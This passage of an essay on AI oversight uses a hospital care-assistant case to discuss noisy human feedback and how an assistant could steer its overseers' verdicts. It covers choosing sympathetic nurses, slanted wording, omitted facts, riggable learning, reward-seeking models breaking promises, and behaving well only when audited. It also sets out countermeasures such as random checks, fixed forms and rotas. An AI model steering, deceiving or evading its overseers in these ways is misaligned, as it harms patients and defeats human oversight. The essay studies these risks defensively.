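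A language model that stands in for the overseer may lose this information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on similar kidney decisions. The models matched people well on clear cases but often departed from the majority on contested ones, and they rarely chose the coin flip. Training four smaller models on about 4,000 human decisions made them choose it more often, but mostly where the person had not. They missed over three-quarters of the decisions on which the person had been undecided. Newer models may do better, but a model's confidence about what a nurse would say is not evidence that the nurse would be sure.

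### Asking again

A second answer helps if the overseer's errors are independent. In case A with an error rate of 15%, an assistant that acts only after hearing "no harm" twice gets an expected value of 0.73, more than double the 0.33 from one answer. It needs to ask again only if the first answer is "no harm", which happens 55% of the time. Acting on the majority of three answers raises the expected value to 0.81, a much smaller gain.

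The errors won't be independent if the overseer remembers the case and repeats the earlier answer, or misreads the same sentence both times. The hospital could wait a few days before asking again, and change the names and the order of the details. If the surgery is that afternoon, it has to ask a different person.

Rewording the question is another check. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

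They also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange with an AI very differently on separate occasions. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real opinion, as when someone rated a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. But when the exchange involved values, most of the inconsistencies seemed to come from people weighing real considerations differently each time.

An assistant that discarded inconsistent answers about harm would lose many of the cases it most needs to learn about, though discarding such answers is reasonable when measuring a model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. Slight preferences proved inconsistent, so the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

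Discarding inconsistent raters is risky too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who rates every request at 95 is perfectly consistent. A hospital that filters its overseers this way may be changing its definition of harm, so it should check which verdicts change before accepting the result.

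### Supplying facts, using panels and allowing time

Giving people more facts helps when they lack them, but doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separately measured ambiguity (how unsure individuals were) and disagreement within the group as people rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21% for the word pairs and 26% for the comments. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 22% for the word pairs and 11% for the comments.

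The wrong remedy sometimes increased disagreement. Adding context to every item raised it by 2% for the word pairs and 4% for the comments, perhaps because people who understood an item better saw more to disagree about. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier work in which discussion failed to settle disputes because the context was missing. The assistant should therefore check that each overseer has the facts before convening a panel. In case A, that means telling them what the news is and exactly what the patient agreed to.

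Even with the same facts, people judge harm differently. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. A hospital therefore can't confidently predict a nurse's judgment from their background.

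A panel's majority can make such a question look settled when it isn't. Suppose 60% of a large nursing staff would call case A harm, 40% would not, and each person would always give the same answer. A random panel of three would reach the minority verdict 35% of the time, and a panel of nine would still do so 27% of the time. If the record shows only "no harm", readers can't tell that the verdict depended on who was on the panel.

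The assistant should store the split with the verdict, along with the reasons on each side. If three of nine people call an act harmful, the assistant should not conclude that the chance of harm is one in three. The hospital has to decide how many objections are enough to stop an irreversible act.

The assistant could also learn a separate definition for each overseer. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this in simulated grid worlds. The program learns one set of goals from each expert's demonstrations, then asks an expert to compare pairs of behaviours to set the weight of each. In a simple world where an agent could rescue people or fight a fire, 10 comparisons gave a reasonable balance and 25 gave a close match to the preferences it was asked to follow. This method keeps the conflict between overseers visible until the last step, but whoever answers the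 comparisons decides how to resolve it.

It is harder to tell whether more time to think helps. The kidney participants were slower when they departed from their usual choice, so a few more seconds may not help. A day's delay or a discussion with colleagues gives people a better chance to notice something they had missed. Everyone should record a verdict before the discussion, so that the hospital can tell whether people changed their minds or went along with a senior colleague. There is no time for any of this on the day of surgery, which is another reason to ask about case A during training.

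### Which answer counts when a view changes

Suppose a nurse says case A is harm in March and says it is not harm in June. If the assistant reweights its definitions after each answer and assumes the same error rate both times, the two answers cancel out and all seven definitions are equally likely again. This is the right result if the answers are random, but if the nurse changed their mind for a good reason, the assistant fails to learn their new view. If the assistant instead always follows the latest answer, a mistake the nurse makes when tired can override an answer they had considered carefully.

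Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both, or neither. Their results show why choices alone can't settle this. Over the sessions, the participants whose answers were steadier came to rely on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or working out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better.

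The assistant could show the nurse both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If the nurse names a fact or consideration they had missed in March, the June answer should count, and the assistant should review other precedents that rest on the old reasoning. If the nurse can't explain the change, neither answer should become a precedent, and the case should go to the ethics committee. People's explanations may be rationalisations, but they provide information the two verdicts lack.

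Precedents can also go out of date without anyone contradicting them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system strongly tied to users' past preferences will fit worse and worse as society changes. A hospital still using a definition of death from before heart transplants would have this problem. Each precedent therefore needs a review date.

However, the newest answer isn't necessarily the best. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A later answer may also result from someone's influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that even short conversations with a chatbot can have lasting effects.

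### When there is no answer to discover

All these remedies treat the overseer's answer as evidence of a view the overseer already holds. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in many areas "the preference does not exist before the question". People form a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different judgement. If this is true of case A, the error rate e has no clear meaning, because the overseer has no prior view to misreport. If an assistant keeps asking until the answers agree, its questions might be producing the agreement.

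The argument is persuasive only for some cases. The people who wavered over the controversial kidney decisions were almost perfectly consistent on the clear ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many preferences are real and that even weak ones can be informative. Someone who chooses the same option in three out of four contexts has a measurable leaning that a system can reasonably learn from.

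Even if nobody had a view about case A beforehand, someone has to decide whether to tell the patient. Judges regularly face cases that legislators did not foresee, and they are still expected to rule on them. The overseer can likewise decide the case instead of reporting a view they already held, and a decision by an informed and accountable person is better than defaulting to the candidate definition with the most weight. A good answer is then one that the overseer reached with the facts and enough time, and would reach again if the question were worded differently.

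The drawback of this reply is that the assistant will need to ask more questions than the theory predicts. An answer of "no harm" in case A settles case B only if the overseer is applying a definition they already have. If they are deciding case A for the first time, they might decide case B on other grounds, so the assistant should also ask about B before relying on the result.

The reply also fails if two fair descriptions of case A lead the same careful panel to opposite decisions. The assistant words the questions on this ward, so it would effectively decide the answer by choosing which description to use.

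## How an agent can steer the answers, and how to prevent it

The assistant chooses whether to raise a case, which case to raise, whom to ask, when to ask, which facts to include and how to describe the case. Each of these choices could help an assistant that scores well on smooth days get the answer it prefers in case A, "no harm".

| What the assistant chooses | How it could get "no harm" in case A |
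|---|---|
| Whether to flag the case | It treats the delay as routine, so nobody hears about it |
| Which case to ask about | It asks about a patient who agreed to wait for a minor test result, and applies the verdict to A |
| Whom to ask | It picks a nurse who always puts patients' stated wishes first |
| When to ask | It waits until the end of a long shift |
| Which words to use | It describes the delay as keeping a promise |
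| Which facts to leave out | It doesn't mention that the patient's father is dying |

An assistant can steer the answers without making a false statement or relying on a careless overseer. If 60% of the nurses firmly believe that case A is harm and 40% firmly believe it isn't, a nurse picked at random will say "no harm" 40% of the time. An assistant that could predict each nurse's view could get that answer every time by choosing which nurse to ask.

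### Steering with and without intent

An agent steers deliberately if it predicts how the overseer would respond to different questions and chooses one because of the response it expects. Training can produce the same behaviour in an agent that makes no such prediction. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that human feedback rewards what people believe an AI did, which may differ from what it did. In an early experiment they cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so people approved. The agent controlling the hand had no plan to fool anyone, but training strengthened whatever behaviour earned approval.

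Queries could drift in the same way. Suppose developers reward the assistant for smooth days, and during training it happens to use two different descriptions for delays like the one in case A. Overseers answer "no harm" to the first description 60% of the time and to the second 40%. Smooth days follow the first description more often, so training makes that description more common, although nobody chose it for that reason.

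Models also slant descriptions when nothing rewards them for it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested changed the framing of the source in about 15% of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These models are now old, and the sources were news interviews and product reviews. In the interviews, the framing changed from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral at fairly similar rates. Slants like these would partly cancel out over many questions, but a slant that training rewards would not, because it always favours the same answer.

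A model that tries to satisfy its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, acts just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model pursues reward for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task above all else, while the company's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the task.

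The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

The experiment suggests that how queries are scored matters a great deal, though it didn't test queries, and released models do get safety training. An assistant with the late version's disposition would ask fair or convenient questions depending on whether it believed its grader rewarded fairness or smooth days. Reading its written reasoning would catch only some of this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.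 Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason, so an announced audit could make an assistant's queries look better than they usually are.

### The child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can steer what it learns. They consider agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. That parent's answer decides the goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

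Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it believes about its parents beforehand:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
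| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choices can shift the expected result. For example, a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1, the child asks the mother and learns nothing new.

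A process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. If h is a complete history of actions and observations, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and R_h is the goal it learns from h (or the average, if h leaves several possible), then

Σ_h P(h | π) · R_h

has to be the same for every π, and this must also hold from any later point in the process. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child passes this test, because either parent gives it an even chance of each career.

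A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible world and P(R | μ) gives the chance that R is the right goal in that world. All the agent can do is find out which world it is in. If the parents always agree, the child's question does just that.

If the parents may disagree, no such fact exists. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child becomes certain that it should be a banker if it asks the mother, or a doctor if it asks the father. Both careers can't be certainly right in the same world, so the choice of parent must determine which career is right, though the child doesn't know in advance which career that will be.

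This ignorance is a weak protection. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it must help, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An assistant that could swap the "harm" and "no harm" buttons on the overseer's screen might do something similar. If both answers were equally likely, the swap would reverse every verdict without changing the expected one.

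Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a loss to rig them. Suppose asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although it needlessly loses a point by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every goal it might learn. They also showed that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals leads the agent to make such a choice.

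The nurses on the ward are like the parents. An assistant that knows nothing about their individual views can't rig the answer by choosing which nurse to ask. As it gets to know them, it becomes more like the child who can predict both parents. Learning a separate definition of harm for each nurse keeps their disagreements visible, but it also lets the assistant choose the nurse who is likely to give the answer it wants.

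### What protects an honest learner

An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to shift them by choosing a question. It starts with a 3/7 chance that case A is harm. Suppose it asks about case B. The answer "harm" has a chance of 1/7 and leaves only the definition w, under which A is harm too. The answer "no harm" has a chance of 6/7 and leaves six definitions, two of which make A harm. On average, the chance that A is harm is then

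1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 2/6 = 3/7

which is where it started. The same is true of every other question. If the assistant could foresee that a question would lower the chance of harm on average, it should already have lowered it without asking.

This protects the average belief but not the decision. With the usual stakes, the assistant would go ahead in case B if it asked nothing, but would refrain if it first learned that A is harm. Asking about A therefore lowers its chance of going ahead in B from 100% to 57%, although the average chance of harm in B is still 1/7. An assistant that only wanted to go ahead would avoid asking about A, even though one that wanted to avoid harm would value the answer.

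Even the average is safe from steering only if the assistant has a correct model of how overseers answer. Suppose a nurse has no settled view of case A and says "no harm" 80% of the time when given one description and 30% of the time when given another. An assistant that knows this learns nothing about the definition of harm from either answer, so it should keep its estimate at 3/7. But if its rule is to believe whatever the nurse says, the expected chance of harm after asking is 20% with the first description and 70% with the second, so the assistant can rig the process by choosing the description.

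An assistant that always takes the overseer's word is following the child's rule, even though that rule sounds the most obedient. A better rule is for the assistant to treat the answer as evidence and take into account how it asked. This also fails when the overseer has no view until someone asks, because the answer then isn't evidence of a view they already held. In that case, the hospital has to specify which question's answer counts.

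### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise the reward described on a note in an envelope. The agent can't change a note that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can slip in a note of its own. To prevent this, the agent is told to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what would otherwise have been there.

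To apply this to questions, developers choose a default way of behaving, such as going straight to the mother. The right goal in each possible world is then the one the agent would have learned there by following the default. The agent can behave differently, because it only has to work out what would have happened if it had followed the default.

The researchers tested this in a small grid containing both parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct, but the father was nearer. An ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. If it asked neither, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers.

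| What the agents believe | Ordinary agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
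| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the most worrying result, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent could predict this, but hearing it would have replaced the agent's goal, which was half "banker", with one that was all "doctor". So it avoided asking and earned 4.9, measured by its mixed goal. A care assistant that expects to hear "harm" could have the same reason not to raise case A.

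These scores somewhat overstate how well the remedy works, because the researchers defined the correct answer as the one the default would produce. A hospital would have to define the correct answer itself. It could count an act as harm if a particular panel would call it harm after reading a clerk's description of the case on a standard form. The assistant could still ask a nurse, but the nurse's answer would only be evidence of what the panel would say, so the assistant would gain nothing by describing the case to the nurse in a flattering way.

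Someone would have to define the panel, the form and the act of asking so precisely that a capable agent couldn't satisfy the definition in an unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open, and warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The hospital would therefore have to settle much of the process in advance, which is awkward when it is asking questions because it expects to revise its definition of harm.

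### How easily AI systems move people's judgements

Recent experiments suggest that AI advisers can sway people fairly easily, so an agent with an incentive to steer its overseers could do damage. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser for imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Some of the advisers were told to push a harmful option covertly. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with such an adviser and in 28% with a neutral one, although the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative adviser a list of psychological tactics made it hardly any more effective, so a hidden aim was enough. Even without the list, more than 85% of people found the manipulative adviser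 helpful.

A query doesn't have to recommend an answer, but an assistant could easily include the one it expects, with a reason. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested something close to this with 165 people and a series of moral dilemmas. Some participants joined a video call with six actors posing as fellow participants, and heard four of them give the same unpopular answer before their own turn. Others heard the same kind of answer from a supposed AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On a scale where lower scores mean more conformity, the groups averaged 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The "AI" was a set of recordings, so the experiment measured the effect of believing that an AI had reasoned about the dilemma. An assistant should probably withhold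 its own verdict, and especially its reasons, until the overseer has answered.

A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments can last at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

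The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate again. The comparison with the neutral chatbot can't rule out this drift as the explanation for the change, because those ratings started near the middle, but the researchers report a separate analysis that does. If they are right, asking a nurse about the same case again a few days later wouldn't expose a steered answer, because the nurse would sincerely repeat it.

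*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment most like a query, in which different models gave people the same information in different words. On average, 27.6% of decisions changed, and 2.8% changed harmfully. The first figure is more relevant to case A, because nobody can say in advance which answer is harmful. Participants' written explanations linked the changes to wording that triggered known biases, such as loss aversion, although some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

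Scanning queries for manipulative language may not help much. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how the beliefs of 1,035 people changed when they asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some people used a version with a hidden aim. The researchers also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that tried to predict the change directly did better, but their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, so they explained at most a quarter of the variation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. A hospital that tests its assistant's queries would need to measure both.

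None of these experiments tested professionals answering short questions about their own work. Several gave the AI a whole conversation in which to persuade people, and a query gives an assistant less opportunity to do that. But an overseer may know the case only from the assistant's description, whereas someone deciding what to buy can usually look at the product.

### Whether an AI must know our values to ask well

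Even an assistant that isn't trying to steer the answers has to decide what to ask and how to ask it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a well-motivated AI could do this without already knowing our values. It would explain the options and their consequences informatively, then let people choose. If it could see that the answer would depend on the phrasing, it would ask people how they wanted the question phrased. If that didn't settle the matter, Shah would have it pick at random or take an average.

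Armstrong disagrees in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, arguing that even knowing when to ask depends on knowing what people care about. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. It is also hard to say when the AI should go up a level and ask how to ask. It could do so whenever it is able to get any answer it likes, but a very capable AI might always be able to do that, and would then have to ask how to ask about every six-centimetre move. When it does go up a level, it should phrase the new question so that the answer reflects what people would want on reflection, which is much easier if it already knows what they would want. Armstrong therefore thinks asking well takes far more knowledge of human values than people normally assume.

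Shah replied that a person, Alice, can help Bob in this way without knowing what he would want after long reflection, and that she could even help an alien. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word is the worst thing that could happen. Armstrong answered that Alice would first need a theory of the alien's mind, or she would project human assumptions onto everything it said. Shah agreed that she should learn one first and be very conservative until then.

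Armstrong wasn't sure that she could. He imagined the reverse situation, in which an alien studying humans decides that we mean what we say in public and under strong emotion, but not what we say calmly in private. People calmly explain that this is wrong, and the alien discounts the explanation because they gave it calmly. One commenter replied that the alien is surprisingly confident. An alien properly unsure of its theory would hesitate to act on it.

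Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, defended a different approach, in which the AI learns the concept of being helpful and following norms, and acts only on plans that match it. Armstrong had objected that an AI could persuade someone with a video that looks ordinary but whose colours hypnotise that particular viewer. A human judge would approve the video, but Byrnes's AI would compare the concept with the whole plan as the AI understands it, including the hypnosis.

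Shah seems to be right about knowledge, at least for systems like the care assistant. A model that has learned from human writing is much more like Alice helping Bob than Alice helping an alien. It doesn't need to know whether case A is harm to see that the overseer should hear about the dying father. Armstrong's objection is stronger on motivation. Shah assumes that the AI is well-motivated, and Armstrong argues that a malevolent one would do all it could to get around a duty to ask. The late version of o3 broke its promise when it believed that doing so was to its advantage, which is a reason to doubt that training for capability produces good motivation by default.

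An agent can also steer the answers when it asks people how a question should be worded, because it has to word that request too. A hospital can limit this by setting rules for describing cases before any particular case comes up, when nobody yet knows which answer a rule would favour.

### Taking the choices away from the assistant

A hospital that doesn't trust the assistant's motives can let someone else make the choices in the table. The choice of case is the hardest to hand over, because finding contested cases is the assistant's job. Jessica Taylor considered a stark version of this problem in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. A system has several predictors of how a person would answer questions. One is good, but nobody knows which, and the others may be malicious. Paul Christiano had proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree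 and asking the person those. But a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about a bizarre question that might harm or mislead the person, just so that the person is asked it.

Taylor's version takes questions as they come:

1. Take the next question that arises in normal use.
2. Compare the answers of the predictors that have done well so far.
3. If they roughly agree, use their answer.
4. If they disagree significantly, ask the person, use the person's answer, and score each predictor against it.

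A malicious predictor can now only wait for a suitable question to turn up, and naturally arising questions are unlikely to be dangerous. The predictors might still disagree at a bad moment, such as just before surgery. Taylor's partial solution is to look for likely questions in advance, but with a deliberately weak search that considers few candidates and doesn't examine the predictors' inner workings. A choice among 1,000 ordinary cases can carry at most about 10 bits of information from the predictors, too few to compose a manipulative message, while a search through every possible hundred-word description could carry hundreds of bits.

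This advice conflicts with methods that work well when the members of a committee are ignorant but not malicious. Reddy and colleagues construct the artificial sequence on which their networks disagree most, and a malicious network could exploit such a search. Changing one feature of a real case is a reasonable compromise. Taylor's scheme also needs at least one good predictor, and overseers whose answers are reliable enough to identify it. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions would grow little faster than the number of predictors. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that such guarantees are hard to get for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones.

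On the ward, a separate program could select the cases, as long as its score doesn't depend on the answers. The program should read the hospital's original records, because the assistant could leave things out of its summaries. If developers build the program from the same model as the assistant, it may have the same blind spots.

As with the automated screen, the hospital should check a random sample of all the assistant's decisions, including those it didn't flag. If the assistant wrongly stays silent about one decision in a hundred, the ward's nine random checks a day have a 95% chance of finding such a decision within about 33 days. That is soon enough to reveal a repeated failure, but too late to protect the first patients affected. The assistant must not be able to tell which decisions will be checked, or it could behave well only when it expects a check.

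A log of the cases that the assistant considered but didn't ask about would speed up the search. Each entry could include how the candidate definitions disagreed and what value the assistant put on an answer, so that reviewers could start with the cases where the definitions disagreed most. The log can't include cases that the assistant never recognised as contested, and a deceptive assistant could falsify it. Reviewers would need to compare it with records that the assistant doesn't write.

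A form with fixed wording would keep the assistant from choosing how to phrase the question. The form could cover what will happen, what the patient knows and has agreed to, what she could lose either way, and whether anyone could undo the result. But if the assistant fills in the form, it can still write "family news" instead of saying that her father is dying. Byrnes has suggested a stricter arrangement, in which the part of the AI that chooses actions can trigger a report to the overseer but cannot control its contents.

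A form may have its own slant, which the hospital would repeat in every question. To check, someone independent could write a second description of each case from the original notes, and the hospital could give the two versions to different overseers. If one version raised the share of "no harm" answers from 40% to 60%, the hospital would need about 95 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly four days of the ward's questions. That is worth the effort for a form that staff will use for years, but not for a single case. There, one overseer could read both descriptions, and if the verdict changes, the case should go to the ethics committee.

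A second description doesn't show what the overseer took the first one to mean. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe happened, so that a learner can apply their feedback to those believed events. If a nurse says "no harm" believing the news is about a cancelled visit, the verdict applies to cancelled visits, and case A remains unresolved. Nobody can model such beliefs exactly, but the nurse could write one sentence about what they think is happening before giving a verdict. Even with an exact model, the feedback may not determine what the person values unless their beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

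A random rota stops the assistant from choosing a sympathetic nurse, and fixed times for questions stop it from waiting until the nurse is tired. The hospital can also send a case to two people who don't confer. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a stronger version to detect hypnotic persuasion. One AI would present its plan to a judge, and an equally capable AI with the opposite goal would present the best argument against it to another judge. If the judges reacted in wildly incompatible ways, something would probably have gone wrong with at least one of them. The commenter wondered whether the first AI might bribe the second. In case A the test would be less informative, since two honest nurses could easily disagree. Their agreement wouldn't prove much either if both had read the same misleading description.

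Under all these measures, the assistant can still gain from a convenient answer. To reduce that incentive, developers could have a second group of overseers read the full notes for a sample of cases, and reward the assistant when the verdict from its query matches theirs. This is a practical method similar to the counterfactual remedy, because it judges the assistant's query against an answer to a question the assistant didn't write. It requires people with time to read full notes, and a reward-seeking assistant might ask fairly only when it thought a case could be in the sample.
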